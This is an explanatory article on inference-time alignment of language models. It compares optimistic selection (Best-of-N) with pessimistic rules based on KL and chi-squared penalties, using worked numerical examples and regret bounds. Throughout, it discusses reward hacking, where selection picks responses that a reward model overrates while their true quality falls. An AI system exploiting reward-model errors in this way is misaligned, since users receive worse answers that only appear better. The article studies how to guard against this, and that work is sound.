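# Exploration versus pessimism in inference-time alignment of language models

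## What are optimism and pessimism when a model's responses are chosen after sampling?

Inference-time alignment is a family of methods for improving a language model's responses without changing the model. A program draws several responses to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and a selection rule determines which one the user gets. Optimism and pessimism are two ways a selection rule can treat a high score.

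Suppose the program draws a thousand answers to a maths problem, and the scorer, which works on a scale from 0 to 1, gives 999 of them 0.5 and the last one 1. The top-scoring answer may be the only one that gets a hard step right, or it may be a wrong answer with some feature that the scorer overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) points to formatting and surface patterns that raise scores without making an answer more correct. The program can't tell which is the case, because its only evidence is the score, which may be wrong. An optimistic rule picks the top-scoring answer. A pessimistic rule discounts the high score, or limits how much influence it can have, because it may be an error. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) presents this as a dilemma, since an optimistic rule is misled by scoring errors and a pessimistic rule may pass over the best answer in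 the pool.

### Sample, score, select

The candidates come from the base model, also called the reference policy. This is an unmodified language model that defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, with q(y) the probability of response y. The scorer is the reward model, usually another language model trained to rate responses. Its score, r̂(y), is a proxy for the true reward r(y), which is what one actually wants from the response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a set of software tests. The true reward is unknown when a response is selected. Reward hacking occurs when a selection rule picks responses that score high on the reward model while their true reward falls.

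Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its squared error, averaged over the responses that the base model produces. A reward model can have an average squared error of only 0.001 while being exactly right on 999 responses in a thousand and wrong by a full point on the remaining one. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest score is accurate.

The main alternative to selecting among sampled responses is to retrain the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then adjust the language model's parameters until its responses score higher. Hsu and colleagues give three reasons for selecting instead. Repeated training is expensive, many models are available only as black boxes behind a commercial interface, and an operator can redirect the system to a new task just by swapping the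 reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes the second reason in its definition of the method, which neither updates the parameters nor needs access to them. Selection requires computation each time the model is used, because the operator must generate a new batch of candidates for every prompt. For this reason, Huang and colleagues measure computation by the number of responses that a method draws and scores.

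Best-of-N is the simplest and most common selection rule. It draws N responses independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, so N is its only setting.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) presents Soft Best-of-N as a generalisation of Best-of-N. It also draws N responses, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)/beta). When beta is close to zero, it almost always picks the highest-scoring response, as Best-of-N does. When beta is very large, all the candidates have nearly the same chance, so the result is effectively an ordinary draw from the base model.

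In the example of the thousand answers, Best-of-N always returns the outlier. With the same candidates and scores, Soft Best-of-N returns it about 96% of the time at a beta of 0.05, 13% of the time at 0.1, and 0.3% of the time at 0.5, which is close to the 0.1% of a random pick.

### Distance, regret and coverage

Many pessimistic rules penalise distance from the base model, so they need a way to measure it. In this literature, a policy is anything that returns responses with certain probabilities, so the base model and "draw a thousand responses and keep the best" are both policies. Let p(y) be the probability that a policy returns the response y. Two measures of the policy's distance from the base model appear repeatedly.

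The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, looks at the responses that the policy returns and averages the logarithm of how much likelier the policy is to return them than the base model:

KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The chi-squared divergence looks at the responses that the base model produces and averages the squared amount by which the same ratio departs from 1:

χ² = ½ · Σ q(y) · ( p(y)/q(y) − 1 )²

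The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the policy and the base model agree. They differ in how they treat responses that are much more probable under the policy than under the base model, because KL takes the logarithm of the probability ratio and chi-squared squares it. A policy that often gives responses the base model almost never gives can therefore have a moderate KL divergence but a very large chi-squared divergence.

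Soft Best-of-N belongs with the methods that use a KL penalty. As N grows with beta fixed, its output approaches the distribution that maximises the average score minus beta times the KL divergence from the base model, so beta is also called the penalty strength. The approximation needs more draws when beta is smaller. Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but N limits its KL divergence from the base model to at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for a thousand draws.

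The loss that ultimately matters is regret, not distance. Regret is the average true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the rule under study. If the comparison policy answers 90% of questions correctly and the rule answers 70%, the regret is 0.2. The comparison policy need not be the best conceivable one, because every rule looks bad against an unattainable standard.

Whether a given yardstick is attainable depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to good responses. The coverage coefficient takes the comparison policy's own responses and averages the policy's probability divided by the base model's:

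C = Σ p(y) · ( p(y) / q(y) )

C equals 1 when the comparison policy is the base model itself, and it rises as the policy relies on responses that the base model seldom gives. The direction is easy to get wrong, since a large coefficient means poor coverage. C is also the chi-squared divergence in other units, because C = 1 + 2χ². (Hsu and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, so their chi-squared values are twice as large.)

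We can illustrate the sizes involved with a comparison policy that returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model.

| Share of base-model answers that are correct | Coverage coefficient | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 49.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 499.5 |

The KL divergence triples from the top row to the bottom row, while the chi-squared divergence grows more than a hundredfold. So for the same beta, a policy that favors rare answers incurs a much larger penalty under chi-squared than under KL, whether those answers are good or bad.

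### Drawing a response and selecting it

Exploration, in this setting, means reaching rare responses with a high true reward. It takes two steps, and a method can fail at either.

A selection rule can only return a response that was sampled from the base model. If one base-model answer in a thousand is correct, a hundred draws include a correct one about 10% of the time, a thousand draws 63% of the time, and five thousand draws 99% of the time, whichever rule is used. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the base model's non-negligible probability of producing good responses as the central premise of the whole approach.

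Once the right answer is in the pool, the rule still has to select it. Best-of-N always does if the reward model gives that answer the top score. Soft Best-of-N at a beta of 0.5 almost never does, even when the answer has a perfect score.

Both failures give the user a mediocre answer, but they need different remedies. Drawing more samples or using a better base model helps when the pool contains no good responses, but does little when the selection rule gives high scores almost no weight. Loosening the rule helps only in the second case. The complaint that a method "explores too little" is therefore incomplete until we know whether sampling or selection is at fault, and pessimism can be to blame only when it is selection.

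### Where pessimism comes from

The phrase "pessimism in the face of uncertainty" comes from offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions and receives rewards. An online learner can try an action and see what happens, but an offline learner has only a fixed record of past actions and their results, such as hospital records.

Optimism is the older principle and applies to online learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The learner rates each action by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, which leads it to try actions it has little data on. If such an action is bad, trying it brings the estimate down. Offline, the learner can't try the action, so an overestimate goes uncorrected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same bonus then inflates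 the ratings of exactly the actions the data are least informative about, and the learner confidently picks one of them.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show the problem in the simplest setting, a single choice among several actions with noisy rewards. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for an action with n recorded trials has a standard error of 1/√n. For example, suppose one good action has a true average reward of 0.5 and a hundred trials, while ten worthless actions have a true average of 0 and one trial each. The chance that at least one worthless action looks better than the good one is about 97%. This happens because an estimate from a single trial is so noisy, a pattern that Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation.

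Their remedy "simply flips the sign" of the online bonus, subtracting the uncertainty instead of adding it. With a penalty of two standard errors, the good action's estimate drops by 0.2 and each worthless action's estimate drops by 2. A worthless action now needs a raw estimate of about 2.3 to win, and the chance that any of the ten reaches that falls to roughly one in ten.

Jiang and Xie (2025) also express this protection mathematically in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. They compare a learner who picks the action with the highest estimated reward to one who picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the lowest value that is plausible given the data. The first learner's guarantee depends on the worst estimation error across all actions. The second learner's loss is at most the gap between the best action's true reward and its lower bound,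 however inaccurate the other estimates are. That gap is large if there is little data on the best action, but one can then measure the loss against another good action that has plenty of data.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give the underlying reason for pessimism, which applies to anyone who maximises a proxy. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated, but a single large overestimate can ruin the choice because the maximiser selects the overestimated option. Pessimism accepts more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* states, is that the learner avoids actions that the data cover poorly, even where their true value might be high.

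*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applied pessimism to the training of language models. A developer whose reward model is trained on a fixed set of human judgements is in the same position as an offline learner and cannot check the model's score for an unfamiliar response. The paper measures uncertainty with the chi-squared divergence, because its size indicates how well a reward model's accuracy on the base model's responses carries over to another policy. Huang and colleagues (2025) then used the same chi-squared penalty to select responses after sampling, in a rule named Inference-Time Pessimism.

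Optimism and exploration have slightly different meanings at inference time than in reinforcement learning. The inference-time literature calls best-of-N optimistic, but it adds no bonus for uncertainty. It treats scores as accurate, which Buckman and colleagues would call naive. Exploration also no longer provides information. An online learner gains from trying an unfamiliar action even when the result is bad, and Yu and colleagues note that unfamiliar states are therefore good targets online but should be avoided offline. A program that returns an unusual response to a user learns nothing from it, so the response itself has to be good. The case for optimism is therefore weaker than it is online, and depends entirely on how often high scores are accurate.

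Buckman and colleagues distinguish two forms of pessimism, one that penalizes each choice according to its estimated uncertainty and one that penalizes distance from the policy that generated the data. A distance penalty is a crude special case of an uncertainty penalty, since it treats everything unusual as equally doubtful. They found that this crudeness can keep a learner from ever reaching the best policy, even with unlimited data.

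## Why can drawing more responses make the chosen one worse?

Each extra draw makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. Best-of-N returns the overrated answer whenever it has the top score.

Huang and colleagues use an example with three possible answers in one of their proofs. To put numbers on it, suppose that 10% of the base model's answers to a question are correct. Nearly all the others are obviously wrong, and the reward model scores them 0. But one answer in 20,000 is wrong and gets a perfect 1, while the correct answer gets only 0.978. The reward model's root-mean-square error, the square root of its average squared error, is just 0.01.

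| Draws (N) | How often Best-of-N returns the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% |

By a hundred draws the pool almost always contains the correct answer, so further draws only add chances of drawing the overrated one. At 100,000 draws, nearly every pool contains the overrated answer. The base model and the reward model are the same in every row. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also cautions that a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

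### An early measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall systematically on GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then ran Best-of-N with the smaller models and scored the chosen responses with the gold model. As N increased, the gold score first rose and then fell.

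A simple formula fitted the curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score is

gain = d · (a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The constant b, which produces the fall, shrank smoothly as the reward model got larger.

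The formula implies that the gain declines slowly after its peak, because the KL divergence of Best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and reaches zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at 100 draws, 74% of the peak gain remains at 10,000 draws, and the gain reaches zero at about five million.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores is not enough to cause a fall if the noise and the true reward are independent and both follow a bell curve. Some responses are then chosen partly because their noise happens to be high, so the true reward rises more slowly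 than the score, but it still rises.

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, but the pattern has since appeared elsewhere, and Yu and colleagues call it a common trend. It does not appear with every reward model. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per problem from Mistral-7B, an open model, on a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy was 12% lower than the base model's own when the smallest of their four reward models chose the answers, and 64% higher when the largest did.

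### Most selections come from the top few scores

To see why a small flaw in a reward model can matter so much, imagine ranking all the base model's responses by score. A response's quantile, u, is its position in that ranking, so a response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of what the base model produces. If there are no ties, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws lies below u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. The quantile of the selected response therefore has the density

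N · u^(N−1)

With one draw, 1% of selections come from the top 1% of scores. This rises to 15% with 16 draws, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256. A reward model that is useless only on the top 1% can still have good average accuracy, but with 64 draws nearly half of all selections would come from the range where it is useless.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, make a similar point about tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Going from one draw to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, so average accuracy does settle the first step. At large N, what counts is whether the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, and the wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, the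 top wrong score catches up at roughly

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²) )

Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 73% of the time, and the crossover comes at around 260 draws. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, a correct answer still outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, but the crossover comes at about 7 draws. The formula is only a rough guide to where accuracy peaks, but in this example the number of usable draws falls from hundreds to a handful while pairwise accuracy falls by only two percentage points, a difference that is easy to overlook.

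### When the rise and fall is unavoidable

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the quantile density to work out how expected true reward can change with N. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at score quantile u. The expected true reward of Best-of-N is the average of r(u), weighted by the quantile density N·u^(N−1). As N grows, the weight moves towards the top scores, so expected true reward eventually rises or falls as r does there.

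Their theorem applies to any method that is controlled by a single setting and meets two conditions. First, increasing the setting must shift probability steadily towards higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting must also increase with u. For any such method, including best-of-N, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as the setting increases or changes direction exactly once.

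Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that score between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then 0.09 with one draw, 0.70 with 20, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion does hold if true reward rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

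If true reward decreases with score among the highest-scoring responses, drawing more responses will eventually make the chosen one worse on average, however many times true reward rises and falls at lower scores. Whether it decreases at the top depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are compared with real differences in quality.

For a second draw to help, quantile and true reward must also be positively correlated across all the base model's responses. Khalaf and colleagues require true reward to increase with score at the very bottom of the ranking, but this doesn't guarantee an initial rise. If true reward rose over the lowest tenth of scores and fell from there on, Best-of-N would get worse from the start. With the positive correlation, a single hump and a decline at the top, the Best-of-N curve must rise to one peak and then fall.

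Khalaf and colleagues list three other possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, and a dip followed by a recovery. Yano and colleagues list the same three. Knowing that there is only one peak makes it much easier to find, and Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure, HedgeTune, relies on this.

They also tested how small the flawed region can be and still matter. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set the true reward equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose. Even when this affected the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned Soft Best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than Best-of-N once there were around 50 or more draws.

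### A bound with two terms

The shape of the curve doesn't tell an operator how much true reward is at stake. Huang and colleagues answer that with a bound on the regret of Best-of-N. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, ε the reward model's root-mean-square error and R the maximum reward. Once N is larger than a constant times C·log(R/ε), the regret is at most a constant times

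R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε

The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses. With N draws, one can closely imitate the comparison policy, except on responses that the policy gives more than M times as often as the base model does, where M can be nearly as large as N. Those responses make up at most C/M of the comparison policy's output. Best-of-N always picks the response with the highest score, so its average score is at least as high as that of any such imitation choosing from the same pool.

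The second term accounts for errors in the scores that Best-of-N trusts. Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears in the pool, and the chance of that is at most N times the base model's probability of producing it. So Best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the base model does, and its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average score error on the responses it selects to √N·ε.

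The next table uses a coverage coefficient of 10, an error of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Draws (N) | Too few draws | Trusting the scores | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest near N = 159. At 10,000 draws it has reached the maximum reward, so it no longer guarantees anything.

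These figures are upper limits on the loss, and the actual loss can be smaller. The three-answer example has the same coverage, error and maximum reward, and its actual regret relative to a policy that always answers correctly is 0.005 at 100 draws and 0.39 at 10,000. Its best N is about 73. Gao and colleagues' formula also describes a much gentler decline than the bound allows. The bound is loose because it must hold for every reward model with a given average error, including the worst.

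Reducing the reward model's error lowers the bound less than proportionally. If the error drops tenfold, to 0.001, the best N rises to about 740 and the lowest value of the bound falls from 0.19 to 0.04, less than a fivefold improvement. Huang and colleagues also prove that, with a given coverage and error, no selection method can guarantee a regret much below √C·ε. That limit is about 0.03 in the example, again leaving out constants, and a tenfold drop in the error lowers it tenfold.

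### Why one number cannot do two jobs

Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which rules out the possibility that the gap between 0.19 and 0.03 comes only from an overly cautious analysis of Best-of-N. The bound has two parts. First, for any sufficiently large N, there is a problem with good coverage on which Best-of-N loses at least about √N·ε. Second, for every N, there is a problem with good coverage on which it loses at least about ε^(2/3), which is more than ε whenever ε is below 1. So no choice of N can guarantee a loss proportional to the reward model's error.

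The first part comes from rare, overrated answers. An average squared error of ε² allows one response in N to be overrated by √N·ε, and N draws include such a response about 63% of the time. With an error of 0.01 and 10,000 draws, the overestimate can be one point. The second part also relies on the fact that with too few draws, no method can find enough good responses to compete.

In both parts, the operator picks N first, and then there is some problem on which that N does badly. Neither part implies that Best-of-N does badly on a typical problem.

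Best-of-N has this weakness because N controls both how widely it searches and how far it can move from the base model. Its only protection against rare overrated responses is a small N, which also keeps it from reaching rare good ones. If both kinds appear once in a thousand draws, an operator needs thousands of draws to find the good ones and will then also encounter the overrated ones, whatever the exact value of N. Huang and colleagues add that the N at which quality starts to fall may be impossible to know in practice, especially since it can differ from prompt to prompt. Their own rule uses N to control the search and the penalty strength, beta, to limit movement from the base model.

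### The exception for right-or-wrong tasks

The guarantee for Best-of-N is much better under a stricter kind of coverage. Where the coverage coefficient averages the ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to the base model's, uniform coverage takes the ratio's largest value. If the largest value is C_max and N is at least that big, the regret is at most a constant times

R · exp(−N/C_max) + √N · ε

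The loss from drawing too few responses now shrinks exponentially as N grows. With C_max = 10 and the other numbers as before, the bound is about 0.08 at 50 draws, compared with 0.19 at the best N under the general bound. With a well-chosen N, Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit for all methods.

When answers are either right or wrong, a policy that returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, makes each of them more likely by the same factor, so the ratio's average and maximum are equal. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why Best-of-N did well in their experiments, which mostly used questions with a single correct answer. They expect a different result when graders also check the reasoning, as in mathematical proofs.

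When quality comes in many degrees, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base model can be far higher than the average ratio, which is the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues construct a series of responses in which each is four times rarer than the last under the base model but only twice as rare under the comparison policy, so the ratio doubles at each step. If it doubles for 27 steps and then stays fixed, the coverage coefficient is 10 while the largest ratio is about 134 million. The better guarantee would then require at least 134 million draws.

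The exception applies only when N is well chosen. The √N·ε term remains, and the three-answer example, where accuracy fell to 0.7%, was itself a right-or-wrong task.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question how much the general result means for practice. Block also co-wrote the original analysis. They object to judging a reward model by its squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response Best-of-N picks. Instead, they measure how often the reward model ranks two responses differently from the true reward, and they judge a method by its win rate. By these measures, a well-tuned Best-of-N is optimal, and they suggest that its shortfall in the earlier analysis is an artifact of the assumptions. They agree, however, that Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking when N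 is large.

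## How do pessimistic rules restrain the choice?

Huang and colleagues propose Inference-Time Pessimism as a replacement for Best-of-N. The rule has two settings, N and beta. Its caution comes entirely from how it converts scores into chances of selection. It doesn't use a response's text or its probability under the base model.

### The procedure

For each prompt, the program does the following:

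1. It draws N responses from the base model and scores them.
2. It finds a threshold, λ, such that the weights in step 3 average exactly 1 over the pool. The threshold depends on the prompt, so Huang and colleagues write it λ(x).
3. It gives each response the weight w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/beta).
4. It goes through the responses in turn and accepts each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R − λ)/beta is the weight of a response with the maximum reward, R. The user gets the first response it accepts.

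The weight is the probability that the rule returns a response divided by the probability that the base model produces it. The weight is zero for responses that score below the threshold and rises linearly with the score above it.

Suppose there are five equally likely responses, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and beta is 0.1. To find the threshold, the program starts by giving every response a positive weight. The average score is 0.6, and subtracting beta gives a threshold of 0.5. Since 0.2 is below that threshold, the program drops it and solves again, which gives 0.575. Dropping 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.633, and dropping 0.6 raises it to 0.65. The search ends there because both remaining scores are above the threshold and all the dropped ones are below it. Sorting the scores takes most of the time, even for a large pool.

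The response that scores 0.8 has a weight of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and the top one has a weight of 0.35/0.1 = 3.5. Each makes up a fifth of the base model's output, so the rule returns them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In step 4, M is 3.5, so the program always accepts the top response when it comes up, accepts the 0.8 response 43% of the time, and never accepts the others. It needs 3.5 tries on average to accept a response.

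The next table shows the same five responses at other values of beta.

| beta | Threshold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 12% | 16% | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rule becomes greedy as beta approaches zero, and in this example it is already fully greedy at 0.04. As beta grows, the output approaches an ordinary draw from the base model.

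Sometimes the program rejects every response in the pool, which is likely when N is small compared with 1/beta. The published algorithm then returns one more draw from the base model, but Huang and colleagues returned the Best-of-N choice in their experiments. Their proofs also assume a fresh batch of N responses for step 4, whereas the experiments reused the first batch.

### The objective behind the weights

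The weights come from a penalised objective. Among all policies p, the rule aims for the one that maximises

average score under p − beta · χ²(p, base model)

To see why the solution has this form, imagine moving a little probability onto a response y. The average score rises in proportion to r̂(y). The penalty also rises, and because the chi-squared divergence squares the ratio p(y)/q(y), each further bit of probability costs more than the last, by an amount proportional to beta · p(y)/q(y). At the optimum no such move can help, so the quantity

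r̂(y) − beta · p(y)/q(y)

must be the same for every response that the policy returns. That common value is λ, and solving for the ratio gives the weight in step 3. A response with a score below λ isn't worth returning even at the lowest possible cost, so its probability is zero.

In the five-response example, 0.8 − 0.1 · 1.5 and 1.0 − 0.1 · 3.5 both equal 0.65. The policy's average score is 0.94, and subtracting its penalty of 0.095 leaves 0.845. Always returning the top response would score 1, but subtracting its penalty of 0.2 leaves 0.8. An even split between the top two responses leaves 0.825 after the penalty.

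The threshold is never lower than the base model's average score minus beta, so no weight can exceed 1 + R/beta. With a maximum reward R of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the rule can make a response at most 11 times as likely as it was under the base model, however many responses the program draws. Under Best-of-N, the limit is N, the number of responses drawn.

### How chi-squared divergence limits scoring errors

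A reward model's average error can be much larger on the responses a rule selects than on the base model's output. The chi-squared divergence between the two response distributions limits how much larger it can be.

The average error under a policy p equals the average, over the base model's responses, of the error multiplied by p(y)/q(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of the error is ε. The root-mean-square of the ratio is the square root of the policy's own coverage coefficient, C_p, so

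average error under p ≤ √C_p · ε = √(1 + 2χ²) · ε

In the five-response example at a beta of 0.1, C_p is 2.9, so the average error on the returned responses is at most 1.7 times ε.

No comparable formula holds for the KL divergence, as Huang and colleagues point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Suppose that one response in 2,000 is overrated by a full point, all other scores are exact, and a policy returns the overrated response half the time. The average error under this policy is 0.5. The policy's coverage coefficient is about 500 and ε is 0.022, so the formula also gives 0.5. If the overrated response becomes a thousand times rarer but the policy still returns it half the time, the average error is still 0.5, although ε drops to 0.0007. The coverage coefficient rises to 500,000, which offsets the drop in ε, but the KL divergence only rises from 3.1 to 6.6. A KL penalty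 therefore changes little even when the reward model's measured accuracy becomes almost worthless as evidence.

### What a KL penalty lets through

If the objective above has a KL penalty instead, the penalty for extra probability rises with the logarithm of p(y)/q(y), and the optimal weight is proportional to exp(r̂(y)/beta). Soft Best-of-N approaches the resulting distribution. The weight grows exponentially with the score, so a high score can outweigh almost any degree of rarity.

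The earlier pool of a thousand answers, where 999 score 0.5 and one scores 1, shows how the penalties differ. The figures below are how often each penalty's optimal policy returns the outlier if all thousand answers are equally likely under the base model.

| beta | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 5% |
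| 0.001 | 100% | 50% |

The outlier goes from rare to almost certain under KL when beta falls by a factor of ten, whereas its probability under chi-squared rises roughly in proportion to 1/beta.

The penalties also differ in how large a scoring error they guard against. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, apply a known result from reinforcement learning: the policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty also has the best worst case when an adversary may lower the scores within a limit. The limit is that the average of exp(reduction/beta) over the base model's responses must be at most 1. The adversary can therefore lower the score of a response with probability q by at most beta · log(1/q). For a one-in-2,000 response at a beta of 0.03, that is 0.23 points. If the response is overrated by a full point,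 the KL penalty covers less than a quarter of the error. The same reasoning with a chi-squared penalty allows a reduction of up to beta · (1/q − 1)/2, which for the same response and beta is 30 points, far more than the whole scale.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example in which this shortfall is harmful. Half the base model's answers are decent, and their true reward and reward-model score are both 0.5. One answer in 2,000 is excellent, but the reward model gives it 0. Another one in 2,000 is worthless, but the reward model gives it 1. The rest are worthless and score 0. The reward model can easily make these two errors if its training data contained neither rare answer. Nobody could expect a rule to find the excellent answer, but a good rule should at least return a decent one.

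At a beta of 0.03, the chi-squared policy returns the decent answer 99% of the time, while the KL policy returns the overrated one more than 99.9% of the time. The KL policy returns the overrated answer about half the time or more at any beta below about 0.07.

In this example, raising beta to 0.15 makes the KL policy return the decent answer 94% of the time. But it then distinguishes poorly between close scores. Of two equally common answers whose scores differ by 0.1, it returns the better one only 66% of the time, while the chi-squared policy with a beta of 0.03 always does. This tradeoff gets worse as the overrated answers get rarer. If they are a thousand times rarer, a chi-squared beta of about 0.001 is safe, but a KL beta still has to be above about 0.04. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no KL beta works, because every value is either too small to avoid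 overrated answers or too large to distinguish close scores.

KL penalties can also need far more computation than chi-squared penalties. Rejection sampling from a target policy takes about as many draws as the largest weight. That weight is at most 1 + R/beta under chi-squared, but it can be close to exp(R/beta) under KL, as Huang and colleagues point out. With a maximum reward R of 1 and a beta of 0.1, chi-squared needs up to about 11 draws and KL up to about 22,000. At a beta of 0.05, the figures are 21 and nearly 500 million.

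Soft Best-of-N picks directly from the pool, without an accept-or-reject step, but like Best-of-N it can return a response at most N times as often as the base model does. If the target makes some response 22,000 times as likely as the base model does, the pool must hold at least 22,000 responses to match it. With a smaller pool, some of Soft Best-of-N's protection comes from the limit on pool size, as with Best-of-N.

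These results are evidence against relying on KL alone, and KL works better when the scores are lowered to allow for uncertainty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study a learner with a fixed set of rated examples. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward before applying the KL formula. The number of examples it needs depends on how well the data cover the best policy, but not on how well they cover other policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that without the subtraction, the comparable guarantees either require data that cover every policy or get exponentially worse as beta shrinks. Yu and colleagues also lower individual scores, but they do so when selecting among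 sampled responses.

Zhao and colleagues need neither the subtraction nor any coverage condition when the penalty is as strongly curved as chi-squared. However, they measure success by reward minus penalty, which is an easier test than reward alone because the penalty also lowers the comparison policy's score.

### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove the following for any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Once N is at least a constant times (R/beta) · log(R/(beta · ε)), the regret of Inference-Time Pessimism is at most a constant times

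√C · ε + beta · C + ε²/beta

The term √C·ε accounts for good responses that the reward model underrates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the comparison policy's average score is at most √C·ε below its true reward.

The term beta·C represents the loss due to caution. A policy that favours rare responses receives a penalty of about beta·C/2, so the rule may not imitate it even when its scores are higher by that amount.

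The last term, ε²/beta, accounts for overrated responses that the rule returns. They can inflate its average score by up to √C_p·ε, where C_p is the rule's coverage coefficient, which has not been bounded in advance. But the rule moves towards such responses only if their scores outweigh the penalty, which is about beta·C_p/2. Since √C_p·ε is never more than beta·C_p/2 + ε²/(2·beta), the penalty offsets all but at most ε²/(2·beta) of this inflation. Pessimism therefore removes C_p from the bound, so the only coverage coefficient left is that of the comparison policy.

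The next table uses the same values as the earlier Best-of-N table: a coverage coefficient of 10, an error of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1. It again leaves out constants.

| beta | √C · ε | beta · C | ε²/beta | Bound on regret | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.14 | 11,500 |
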